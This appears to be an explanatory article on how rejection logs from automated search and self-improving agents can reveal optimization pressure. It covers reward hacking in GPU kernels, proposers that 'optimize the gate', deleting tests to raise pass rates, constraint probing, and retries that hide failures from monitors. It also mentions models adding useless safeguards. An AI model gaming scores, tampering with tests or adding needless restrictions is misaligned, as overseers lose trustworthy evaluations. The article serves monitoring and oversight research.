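# Rejected proposals in automated search as evidence of optimization pressure

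## Automated search and the proposals it rejects

Automated search methods improve a computer system without a person designing each improvement. A program proposes a change, measures the result, keeps the change if it passes some test, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Engineers use these methods to tune machine learning models, rewrite instructions for language models, train models by trial and error and, more recently, let software agents edit their own code.

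Most candidates in an automated search fail. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for two days on the training code of a small language model, and that it ran 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. Most searches discard the failures or use them only as hints for the next attempt. But the failures also show what the search tried, so the people responsible for a system can examine them for signs that the search is pushing toward changes nobody wants.

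### The search loop

A *proposal* is a candidate change that a search puts forward, such as a configuration, a prompt, a policy update or a code edit. The *proposer* generates proposals and may be a random sampler, a fitted statistical model, a policy in training or a language model. The *gate* is the step that accepts or rejects a proposal, by score, rule or both. The *incumbent* is the currently accepted version, which a proposal must beat or replace. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle of proposing and gating as the common pattern behind agents that update themselves, with a test suite or an automated reviewer as the typical gate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the central stages Propose, Evaluate and Commit.

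In AutoML (automated machine learning), a proposal is usually a set of hyperparameters, the settings an engineer would otherwise choose by hand before training. One common proposer is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). As *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, TPE splits past trials at a threshold into a better and a worse group, then fits a probability density to each, *l* for the better group and *g* for the worse. It samples new configurations from *l* and suggests the one with the highest ratio *l*/*g*. A bad trial still affects later suggestions because it raises *g* for similar configurations, which lowers their ratio.

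Prompt optimization applies the loop to written instructions. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), a language model reads a record of how a prompt performed on a small batch of tasks, along with feedback such as compiler errors, and writes a revised prompt. The revision joins the pool of candidates only if it scores better than its parent on the same batch.

In reinforcement learning, a proposal is an update to the policy, the model's learned way of choosing actions or words. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, replaced its current network with a new version only if the new one won at least 55% of games against it, according to *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020). In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an acceptance test for updates to language models. Training and text generation often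 run on separate software that assigns slightly different probabilities to the same text, so an update can look good in training and be worse in use. Their method estimates that gap for each candidate update and restores the previous checkpoint if the gap is unfavourable. Much reinforcement learning of language models has no such step. According to *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods update the policy from the current batch of rewards without observing the effect of the update. Such training leaves no rejected updates to examine, and the nearest equivalent is the outputs that earned a low reward.

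Agents that edit their own code are one kind of "self-evolving" agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines these as agents that use their own experience or feedback to modify their parameters, context, tools or architecture so that they perform better later. AIDE², a system from Weco AI, is a well-documented example. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes its two nested loops, in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent and the rewritten agent then works on a fixed set of AI research tasks. The system grades the inner agent's solutions on data that agent could not see. In one eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the accepted agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

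AIDE² depends on two measurements of the same work. The proposer can see the *visible score* and try to improve it, while the *hidden score* comes from data or tests the proposer never sees. The private grade in AIDE² is only partly hidden. The agent being revised cannot see it, but the outer agent that writes the revisions reads the grades of all earlier versions and can learn from them.

### Pressure from the gate and from the proposer

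*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favours proposals that raise its score. Some of it comes from the gate. A random sampler generates the same mix of proposals throughout the search, so any improvement in the incumbent is due entirely to which proposals the gate accepts. The rest of the pressure comes from a proposer that learns from earlier outcomes and so changes what reaches the gate.

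Researchers have varied each of these while holding the other fixed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a synthetic test by Ma and Wu, who sent the same stream of candidate updates for a simulated pushing task through different gates. A gate with a conservative confidence bound admitted none of them, while one based on a paired statistical test admitted 31.6%. Because the proposals were identical, a count of rejections alone may reflect the gate's strictness more than the proposer's behavior.

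He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, did the reverse, keeping the acceptance test fixed and changing the proposer. Their system revises a small set of rules that choose among five existing algorithms for streaming video. A revision goes live only if it improves average quality across all the networks served so far without making any of them noticeably worse. From a starting quality score of 1.427, a decision-tree proposer reached 1.633, evolutionary search 1.771 and a language model 1.794. The language model could read a log of its earlier candidates and their test results, but it also saw detailed measurements of every network. The comparison therefore shows that the proposer matters, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from rejections. *Parameter-Efficient Deep Learning for Ultrasound-Based Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) makes a simpler comparison. With 500 evaluations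 each, TPE beat random search, which ignores earlier results, by three percentage points.

Newer systems deliberately give the proposer information about rejected proposals. *SkillOpt* (2026) keeps a buffer of rejected edits, with the drop in score each one caused, and shows it to the language model that writes the next edits. In the agent described in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026), a rejected candidate does not change the population of accepted versions, but the evidence from it is used in the next round of proposals. Each rejection in these systems therefore depends partly on earlier rejections.

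That makes *drift* possible, meaning a lasting change in the kind of proposals a search generates. Drift is not necessarily a bad sign. TPE is designed to produce it, and a proposer that kept suggesting configurations like its first ones would be a poor one. Drift is a concern when it leads toward proposals that exploit the score.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The score in any search stands in for what the designers want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward hacking*, the machine learning version of this problem, means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

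Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, the small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Their agents optimized each kernel for speed in an isolated test, and the researchers then inserted the kernels into real training programs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but lost over half of that speedup or crashed in training. The original agent produced such kernels in 55% of 38 cases, and the last agent that the AIDE² run accepted did so in 32%. Search therefore does not always make reward hacking worse, although the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

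A random sampler can find a flaw in the score by chance, but a proposer that learns can return to the flaw and exploit it further. Moser and colleagues write that once a proposer can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of the intended objective. They prove that in a fully general setting no gate is safe from this. Suppose the incumbent program outputs 0, and any program that outputs 1 counts as better. A candidate can run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting this candidate admits a program no better than the incumbent, while rejecting it discards a real improvement. Any gate that always reaches a decision must therefore make one of these errors on some candidate.

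The candidate in the proof is contrived, and the theorem gives no rate at which real gates fail. Real gates also have limits on testing time and the number of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that within such limits, exhaustive testing will find an improvement whenever one exists, but only as measured by the limited test. They also construct a chain of updates in which every accepted step raises the measured score and lowers the true one, so someone who looked only at the accepted steps and their measured scores would see steady progress.

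### Why accepted proposals mislead

In an invented example, a coding agent that edits its own code makes 200 proposals. The gate accepts a proposal only if it runs, beats the current version on the visible score, passes on a hidden score and satisfies every *constraint* (a rule that applies whatever the score).

| Outcome (invented log) | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 12 |
| Scored lower than the incumbent | 90 |
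| Crashed | 50 |
| Beat the incumbent on the visible score, failed the hidden one | 30 |
| Scored, then refused for breaking a rule | 18 |
| Total | 200 |

Of the 42 proposals that won on the visible score, 30 (71%) failed the hidden test. An auditor who saw only the 12 accepted proposals would miss this and could conclude that the visible score is an excellent guide, since all 12 did well on both scores. The auditor also couldn't tell how often the agent tried to break the rules. The gate rejects every proposal that breaks them, so the accepted ones would all comply whether the agent had tried 18 times, 100 times or never.

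Statisticians call this selection bias, or survivorship bias when the missing cases are the ones that failed. It also inflates the accepted scores, because a noisy measurement is more likely to clear a threshold when the noise is favourable. The size of this inflation depends on how selective the search was, and it can be calculated.

Accepted proposals also reflect the quirks of the gate that accepted them. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies language models that add safeguards to an agent against failures that never happened. When the gate accepted any change that did not lower the score, it accepted a useless safeguard the first time the model proposed it. The safeguard then stayed, since removing it would not have changed the score either, so its survival was no evidence that it did anything. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 trajectories had acquired a useless safeguard, up from 1 of 60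 after the first.

A *rejection log* is a record of the proposals that were not accepted, with the reason for each rejection and its circumstances. Each entry can show an attempt that does not appear in the accepted versions, along with its score and its place in the sequence. Some systems already store all of this. *MOSCOPT* (2026), which optimizes the written skills of language model agents, records each rejected edit's step number, the scores before and after, a short summary of the edit and the failure patterns associated with it. But the buffer is meant to guide the proposer. It holds ten entries by default and is emptied at the start of every training epoch, so a later auditor would find little in it.

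The reason and the score are most useful together, because a log that records only "rejected" doesn't distinguish a proposal that scored well but was too expensive from one that crashed. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent generated notes for its own use, and the version with the notes scored 0.944 on the development tasks, against the incumbent's 0.927. Both versions scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The gate still rejected the new version because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, and the limit was 1.5.

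In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues found that about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade across three runs had beaten the incumbent on the visible score. The comparable share of near misses in the invented log is 30 of 138, or 22%.

### One rejection, four explanations

Suppose one of the 18 refused proposals in the invented log deleted a slow test, and a rule forbids changes to tests. The entry records what happened but not why, and there are at least four possible explanations.

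A rejected proposal may be ordinary exploration. A search that tries edits throughout a codebase will sometimes edit the tests, and a search that never had a proposal rejected would probably be too narrow to find much. Most of the rejected rewrites that Srikanth and colleagues list are respectable textbook ideas, such as restart rules and tournament selection, and several scored less than 0.01 below the incumbent, a difference they attribute to noise. A rejected proposal may also contain useful edits. In *EVISKILL* (2026), selected edits from rejected revisions often raised the score when applied without the rest, though the scores came from the same training tasks that had prompted the edits.

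It may be incompetence. The model may have lost track of the rule in a long prompt, or mistaken the test for dead code.

The rule behind a rejection may be poorly designed. During the AIDE² run, the agent found a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and added a small patch so that one failure no longer stopped the whole evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues regard this as a repair. A blanket rule against changing evaluation code would have rejected the patch, and in the log it would have looked like an agent tampering with its own grading.

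The search may also be optimizing toward proposals that a good rule forbids. For example, deleting a test that the code fails is an easy way to raise the share of tests passed, so a proposer that learns from scores may try it again in another form. This is the most important case for a monitor to catch, but a single log entry isn't enough to distinguish it from the other three.

Repetition can help tell them apart, but a proposer may also return to rejected ideas for ordinary reasons. *Constraint probing* is a run of proposals that vary around one constraint and so reveal where it lies or how it is checked, whether or not anything intends this. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) had three language models improve an agent by picking edits from a catalogue of 40, with past rejections shown in the prompt. Between 28% and 63% of the valid picks repeated a combination that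 the system had already evaluated. The models still favoured the same rejected edits when the history was removed, so much of the repetition seems to come from a stable preference for ideas that looked good at the start. The edits broke no rule, and nothing in the setup rewarded persistence. Adding one sentence that stated which edits were already in use or had already been rejected cut the repeat rate by 16 percentage points, compared with a neutral list of the same edits. If repetition stops after a plain reminder, the proposer was probably just failing to keep track of past results; repetition that continues is harder to dismiss, though a strong enough preference could still produce it.

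## Recording and sorting rejected proposals

To work out why a search rejected a proposal, an investigator needs the rejected change, the circumstances that produced it and the result of every check. Search software handles most of this information while it runs, but often saves little of it.

### What to store

A useful record of a rejection has these parts:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Content | The complete proposal, plus any reason the proposer gave for it |
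| Parent | The version it modified, and the incumbent at the time |
| Prompt and context | The proposer's name, version and settings, and everything it could read |
| Scores | Visible and hidden scores, for the proposal and for its parent |
| Checks | Each rule the gate tested, the result, and the distance from any limit |
| Checker version | A fingerprint of the rules, evaluation code and data |
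| Time | Start and end of the attempt, and its place in the sequence, counting retries |
| Feedback | The exact message the proposer received afterwards |

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, released EvoTrace, a dataset that comes close to this. It contains 10,672 programs from 121 runs of four systems in which language models evolve programs, on 16 tasks from mathematics and competitive programming. For each run, the dataset includes the settings, the full source of each program, the evaluator's raw output, the links from parent to child, the exact text given to the model and what is needed to rerun the evaluator. The researchers excluded any run they could not replay.

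Rerunning a saved prompt probably won't recover a rejected proposal that nobody stored. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score and gave a language model each program's original context ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran, but they almost never matched the original and typically reached about 76% of its score.

The record should include the proposer's context because it affects which mistakes the proposer makes. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran teams of agents on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train a small language model within limits on file size, training time and evaluation time. Ten specialist agents that could read the results of earlier trials exceeded the evaluation-time limit in 19.0% of 200 trials. When the researchers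 hid those results, the figure rose to 61.5%. The best code already ran close to the limit, and the agents without the history had little way of knowing that. Someone who saw only the rejections might have suspected that the agents were deliberately pushing the limit. Instructions also affect the mistakes, since ten agents that had the history but shared one general prompt exceeded that limit in 59.0% of trials.

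Agents also look up information themselves. In the main Parameter Golf run, 57.9% of parsed shell commands targeted the shared log and related files. A log that the proposer can read is part of its context, so hidden scores need to be stored separately, where the proposer cannot read them.

The checker version is easy to forget but takes little effort to record. Without it, a jump in rejections after someone tightens a rule could be mistaken for a change in the proposer. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares two coding agents on Quran recitation data, fixed a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the files change) of the dataset and evaluator before any run began.

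A rejection also applies only to the conditions under which the proposal was tested. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent spent about ten weeks redesigning an image classifier. The agent found that mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on a ten-class dataset but raised it by 0.77 points on a 100-class dataset with a larger model. An agent that returns to a rejected idea under new conditions may just be doing good research.

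Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to write down its motivation, planned change and budget before each experiment, then add the result. This order is worth copying because an experiment that stops partway still leaves an entry. The rejected code also needs to be preserved. The loop in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* commits each change to Git, the version control system, before testing it, and resets the code if the score does not improve. The log keeps the commit's identifier, but Git can eventually delete commits that no branch or tag points to, so a lasting log needs a tag or a separate copy for each rejected change.

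### Where each kind of search rejects proposals

In AutoML, a trial can be unsuccessful in several ways. It may finish with a worse score than the incumbent, fail with an error, or run but break a limit on something like memory or speed, which makes it infeasible. The search may also prune it, stopping it early because its first results look poor. A pruned trial is a true rejection on partial evidence. Its final score is unknown, so averaging its last score with those of finished trials would be misleading. A failed trial counts as a rejection only if the configuration caused the failure. Status labels don't always separate these cases. Optuna, a popular tuning library, marks a trial that breaks a constraint as complete and stores the constraint values separately, so filtering for failed trials would miss it.

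Infeasible trials can be the most informative. Ning and colleagues also had agents speed up the training of an image classifier while keeping accuracy at 96% or above, and 81 of 97 trials fell below that threshold. One of them trained in 25.165 seconds and reached 95.956%. A later agent kept its recipe, shortened the warm-up period and passed with 96.008% in 25.146 seconds. The official results leave a disqualified trial's training time blank, which prevents it from winning. If no other file recorded that time, the blank would also hide how close the trial came.

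In prompt optimization, most rejections happen at the first small test, such as GEPA's comparison of a revision with its parent. GEPA can also evolve programs, and it rejected 1,708 of 2,137 (80%) in the EvoTrace runs that used it. These are true rejections, but weak evidence about quality. On a batch of three pass-or-fail tasks, one unlucky answer can get a revision rejected even if it is better overall. Rejected revisions are also never scored on the larger validation set. Scoring a random sample of them there afterwards would show how many good ones the small batch rejected, and whether any exploited it.

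The other three systems in EvoTrace recorded no rejections among 8,535 programs. OpenEvolve, for instance, works from an archive of programs instead of a single incumbent, so "accepted" in its log means roughly that a program exists. A closer equivalent of rejection there is a dead branch, a program with no descendants among the eventual winners. By that standard, the searches rejected most of their programs. In typical runs of about 100 programs, the chain from the starting program to the final best was four to six steps long.

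Agents that edit their own code, or other code on a person's behalf, face a series of checks. An edit may fail to compile, fail a test or score too low, or a reviewer, either a person or another language model, may reject it. All of these are true rejections if the edit was a finished proposal. When the reviewer is a model, the checker version includes the model's version and prompt, because a new review prompt changes the rules just as a new test does. The rejected rewrites of AIDE² came from a gate of this kind that relied mostly on scores.

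#### Partial rejection in reinforcement learning

Several mechanisms in reinforcement learning resemble rejection, but only some are true rejections, in which the system builds a complete candidate update, tests it and keeps the old policy.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) rejects proposals in its line search. The algorithm computes a step *s* from the current parameters *θ*, then tests the candidates *θ* + *α<sup>j</sup>s* for *j* = 0, 1, 2, ... Because *α* is less than 1, each candidate moves a shorter distance than the last. TRPO adopts the first candidate that improves the estimated objective and keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy below a limit. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed. If no candidate passes within a set number of tries, the policy stays as it was. Each failed candidate is a true rejection, and the log should show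 which of the two conditions it failed. The test is modest, though, because it uses the same batch of data that was used to compute the step.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces the search with clipping. For each sampled action, let *r* be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let *A* be its advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the average action. PPO maximizes the average of

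min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*).

With *ε* = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The other samples still change the policy and can raise the clipped action's probability further, so clipping doesn't reject anything. The share of clipped samples is a useful sign of how strongly a batch pushes the policy to change, but clipped samples don't belong in a count of rejections.

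Many PPO implementations also stop training on a batch once the KL divergence passes a threshold. The steps already taken remain in the policy, so early stopping limits an update without rejecting it.

Filtering removes rollouts, the policy's individual attempts at a task. For example, a trainer may drop a group of answers to one question because they all earned the same reward, which leaves no comparison to learn from. This discards data without rejecting the policy that produced it. Filtered rollouts are worth keeping in a separate log, because an output removed by a safety filter is direct evidence of how the policy behaves.

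Rolling back a checkpoint is a true rejection if a failed test triggered it, as in the method of Liang and colleagues or the 55% rule for AlphaGo Zero, but not if a hardware fault did. In both cases the software may overwrite the abandoned weights, so anyone who wants to examine a rejected update has to save its weights first.

### How retries hide rejections

A log can miss most rejections even if it records every one sent to it. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a system in which a second language model writes programs that play cooperation games. In one game, the apples that all players collect stop growing unless players spend effort cleaning a river. Opus could change the second model's instructions, feedback, helper code and number of revisions. Over 12 runs, the outer log, which tracked Opus's changes, recorded 100 iterations: 47 kept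 changes, 46 discarded changes and seven baseline measurements.

None of the 46 discards involved invalid code. When the second model wrote a program that failed its checks, the inner loop sent back the error message and asked for another attempt, so the failure never reached the outer log. The same checks block programs that try to access files or the network, so a monitor with only the outer log would miss any such attempts. Gallego also looked for signs that Opus had gamed the score and found none, but inspected the final pipelines, which would not show an attempt that had failed and been undone.

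Other research loops lose rejections in similar ways. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes a 27-day search in which a language model repaired failed experiments and put them back in the queue. Of its 64 repairs, 52 worked the first time. Some reduced the batch size after an experiment ran out of memory, so the experiment that finally ran differed slightly from the one proposed. The scheduler also removed near-identical proposals, which saves computing time but removes repetition that might be useful to a monitor.

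*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) instructs a coding agent to treat any run that prints no score as a crash. The agent may then try a few fixes before it logs "crash" and moves on, so one row can stand for several attempts. Each iteration writes its output to a single file, so a second try under the same iteration number would overwrite the first error.

Agents can also discard drafts before submitting anything. Ning and colleagues gave their agents tools for checking syntax and file size before submitting, and in Parameter Golf the agents made between 2.39 and 2.96 validation calls per submitted trial, depending on their role. The log includes oversized submissions, but not oversized drafts that an agent caught and trimmed.

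These differences make raw rejection rates hard to compare. In *Auto-FL-Research*, Roth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 searches for better ways to train a model across sites that do not share their data, and 11 of the 1,100 logged candidates (1%) crashed. In the three main searches by Ning and colleagues, 560 of 1,197 trials (47%) crashed, exceeded a limit or missed the required accuracy. Roth and colleagues' agents were not necessarily more careful, because their candidates had to pass a code check and a short test run before scoring, and the 47% includes kinds of failure that the *Auto-FL-Research* log does not count as crashes.

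Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, kept all 20 workflows from each search, whereas they say a normal optimizer would discard over 95%. They still removed 1,031 workflows with invalid syntax before their analysis. That made sense for a study of which designs work, but a study of what the proposer attempts would need to include them.

| Research loop | Outcomes in the log | What may be missing |
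|---|---|---|
| *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* | Keep, discard | The cause, unless the score components reveal it |
| *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* | Includes a crash label | Fixes tried before the crash row |
| Gallego | Kept, discarded | Invalid programs inside the inner loop |
| Roth and colleagues | Keep, discard, crash | Possibly candidates that failed the checks before scoring |
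| Safdar and Saadeldin | Accepted, rejected | Restarts under the same entry |
| Ning and colleagues | Nine labels, including five for crashes and broken limits | Drafts that agents fixed before submission |
| Cadet and colleagues | Every workflow with its score | Invalid workflows, after filtering |

To avoid losing rejected proposals, a search system can number each attempt as soon as the proposer produces it, before any check, and link retries to the original proposal. For an existing log, comparing the number of model calls with the number of recorded proposals is a rough test for missing ones. EvoTrace contains 18,400 calls for 10,672 programs. The gap is widest for ShinkaEvolve, with 4,442 calls for 1,872 programs. ShinkaEvolve is designed to reject proposals that resemble earlier ones, yet the dataset lists no rejections for it. Some of the extra calls were surely made for other purposes,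 so the gap is a reason to look more closely, not an estimate of how many proposals are missing.

### Sorting rejections by cause

Once the records exist, an investigator can sort them in this order:

1. Set aside faults in the test system. Ning and colleagues label these "harness abort" and keep them out of the recent results that agents see, since a lost machine is no evidence about a proposal.
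2. Group retries and near-copies, then count both attempts and distinct ideas. In a Parameter Golf run with a single agent, one group of similar ideas accounted for 35 of 200 submissions, including 32 that crashed before using any GPU time.
3. Run the rule checks on everything, including proposals that crashed or scored badly. A gate usually stops at the first failure, so the order of its checks decides the label. In the invented log from the previous section, some of the 50 crashed proposals may also have broken a rule.
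4. Separate limits on resources from rules about conduct. One Parameter Golf trial had a promising score but was 2,056 bytes over the size limit, and a later trial trimmed the excess and succeeded. Deleting a test calls for a different response.
5. Compare each loss of score with the noise. Running the incumbent several times shows how much its score varies by chance, and a smaller loss should go under "undecided".
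6. Put proposals that won on the visible score but failed on the hidden one in a group of their own.
7. Label what each remaining proposal changed and why it seems to have failed, and allow "unknown" as an answer.

Gallego's analysis of the 46 discards is a small example of the last step. Twenty were plain regressions, changes that seemed reasonable but scored worse for no clear reason. Another 23 fell into three recurring patterns. In 11 cases, the second model had too many rounds of revision and spoiled a program that worked. In eight, the instructions were too detailed, and in four, the feedback was too detailed. The remaining three were re-runs of an unchanged setup to see how much the score varied.

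A monitor given only the label "discarded" would count those three proposals as failed ideas, when the agent was measuring noise. Re-running can also be a way to cheat. The gate accepted any score even slightly above the current best, so a lucky re-run would have counted as progress.

The taxonomy has limits as a model for safety monitoring. All 46 discarded proposals had lowered the score, so it has no category for broken rules. Gallego assigned the causes from the agent's own descriptions and the score history, and did not report whether a second person would have agreed. Some of the plain regressions may also be noise, which can make a gate reject a good candidate as easily as accept a poor one. Roth and colleagues report an example of the latter, in which the winner their search picked on a dataset of celebrity photographs averaged 0.001 below the baseline over five repeats.

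An agent's stated reason for a proposal is useful evidence but a poor basis for sorting. Late in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of design, then proposed another small variation on the current one. The code showed that these proposals were variations, so sorting them by the agent's explanation would have put them in the wrong group.

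### Labelling thousands of edits

Sorting by hand works for 46 discards, but for EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to label edits with one or more of nine types: hyperparameter tuning, local refinement, architectural change, composition (adding a component beside existing ones), efficiency, bug fix, external dependency, pruning, and refactoring. They developed the list by reading samples of edits until no new types appeared.

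To test the model's labels, the first author classified 200 edits without seeing them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.77 over the nine types. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of edits. This agreement is good enough to study broad patterns, though the sample came from only three runs and the first author had helped design the categories.

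Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but adding or removing an external library had the strongest link with a better score (odds ratio 3.58), followed by efficiency (1.61) and architectural change (1.55). The library figure needs some caution because it rests on 104 edits, and the researchers report that this was the one label where agreement with the human rater failed.

These types describe programming work and were not designed to detect misconduct. Deleting an inconvenient test would count as pruning, and weakening a check might be labeled a bug fix. A monitor would also need labels for what an edit touched, such as tests, scoring code, permissions or resource limits. Some of these can be assigned from file paths, without asking a model to judge the edit.

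The format of a proposal can also affect the labels. On one programming task, 20% of the lines a model altered restored an earlier line with different numbers in it when the model wrote only its changes, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. Switching formats halfway through a search could therefore look like a major shift in the proposer's behavior.

#### Edits that restore deleted code

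Pelleriti and colleagues also counted how often the models restored deleted lines, which doesn't require a judge. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the models added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Restored lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within a few iterations, then deleted and restored it again.

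The main text describes the restored lines as byte-for-byte copies. According to an appendix, the rate also includes lines that match except for their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower. Either way, searches that are merely inefficient can be expected to repeat themselves a great deal, and a detector that raised an alarm whenever deleted code came back would go off in nearly every run.

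#### Good designs with bad settings

A good idea can also score low. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the constants in them, with 24 evaluations each, which improved the score of 22. For 15 programs, they could compare the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and it matched or beat that score in 13 cases. These programs were not necessarily rejects, but the result suggests that some "plain regressions" are sound designs with badly chosen constants. Checking this requires the full source, because a log of scores doesn't contain the constants.

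#### Public and private scores

Some winners were worse than their scores suggested. On the competitive programming tasks, the search had access to a public score, and the researchers later graded the programs on private tests. In nine of 30 combinations of system and problem, the public score rose while the private one fell. On one problem, the public score improved for both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another problem, private scores fell for three of the four systems. The researchers found that the problem predicted such reversals better than the system did, so anyone comparing two proposers by these reversals should use the same tasks for both.

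## Estimating how strongly the search has selected

How much luck inflates a winning score depends on how many proposals competed and how noisy their scores were, and a good rejection log provides both. The log can also show which features make a proposal more likely to pass the gate. Most methods for making these estimates come from statistics, finance and evolutionary biology. Many assume that proposals are independent, which is rarely true of a search that learns.

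### Acceptance rates

The simplest measure of selection is the share of proposals that the gate accepts. Engineers have long used it to steer evolution strategies, which make random changes to a set of numbers and keep the improvements. Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of these strategies, was among those who independently found the one-fifth rule. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) explains that under this rule, the search takes larger steps if more than a fifth of its changes are improvements and smaller steps if fewer are. According to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), a higher rate usually means that the search is wasting time on minor gains, and a lower rate usually means that too much time passes between gains. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) notes that one fifth is a compromise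 between the best rates on two simple test problems.

The Metropolis algorithm, which draws samples from a probability distribution, has a similar target acceptance rate. For many high-dimensional distributions, it is most efficient when it accepts about 23% of proposed moves. It always accepts a move to a more probable point, and it accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new point's probability divided by the current point's. The 23% includes many moves to less probable points, so it shouldn't be used to judge a gate that accepts only improvements.

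Prompts and code have no single step size, which makes their acceptance rates harder to interpret. A low rate may mean that the proposals are too ambitious, that the incumbent is already about as good as the proposer can manage, that noise is hiding real gains or that the gate is strict. In the invented log from the first section, the gate accepted 12 of 200 proposals (6%), which under the one-fifth rule means the steps should be smaller. But 42 of the 132 proposals that ran and broke no rule (32%) beat the incumbent on the visible score, and by that rate the steps should be larger. The two rates differ partly because the hidden test stopped 30 of those 42. Calculating a separate rate for each check avoids this confusion.

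The gate can also accept changes because of noise. If it re-runs the incumbent for every comparison, a change with no effect will win about half the time. If it instead compares each change with the best score so far, such a change becomes steadily less likely to win, because among *k* equally good versions, the latest has a 1/*k* chance of having the best score.

This gives a quick check on AIDE², the system that rewrites its own research agent. Srikanth and colleagues ran it three times, and it accepted seven, two and four rewrites. If the original agent and its 99 rewrites had all been equally good, the expected number of new best scores would be 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 4.2. Over three runs of that length it would be 12.6, and AIDE² accepted 13. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore no evidence of progress. Better evidence is that the final agent of the main run beat the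 original on all four outside benchmarks, which played no part in the selection.

### How good the best proposal looks by luck

Suppose *N* proposals are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The probability that all *N* scores fall below the incumbent's true score plus *xσ* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

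For large *N*, this distribution of the highest score is close to a standard form called the Gumbel distribution. Its location is *a* = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*), the level that on average one proposal in *N* exceeds, and its scale is *b* = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*)) − *a*. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is *a* + *γb*, where *γ* ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Multiplying by *σ* gives the expected lead of the luckiest proposal:

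*σ*[(1 − *γ*)Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) apply this formula to investment strategies in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* and give a simpler upper bound, *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

In the invented log, 150 proposals received a score. The 50 that crashed don't count, because they had no score that luck could raise. If re-running the same version gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 150 useless proposals will appear about 0.027 better than the incumbent.

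| Scored proposals | Expected lead, in units of *σ* | Expected lead if *σ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.66 | 0.017 |
| 150 | 2.67 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 0.039 |

An auditor who knew only about the 12 accepted proposals would estimate the expected lead at 0.017, well below the 0.027 that the full count gives. But the count doesn't have to be perfect. Leaving out the 18 proposals that broke a rule lowers the estimate only to 0.026. An error in *σ* matters far more, since doubling the noise doubles the expected lead. Re-running the incumbent to measure the noise is therefore usually a better use of time than looking for a few missing entries.

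When proposals depend on each other, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how much luck contributed to the best score. Near-copies tested on the same tasks tend to get lucky or unlucky together, so 150 of them offer fewer chances of a high score than 150 unrelated proposals. A proposer that learns from its scores can combine features that did well by chance, so its best score may owe more to luck than the formula predicts.

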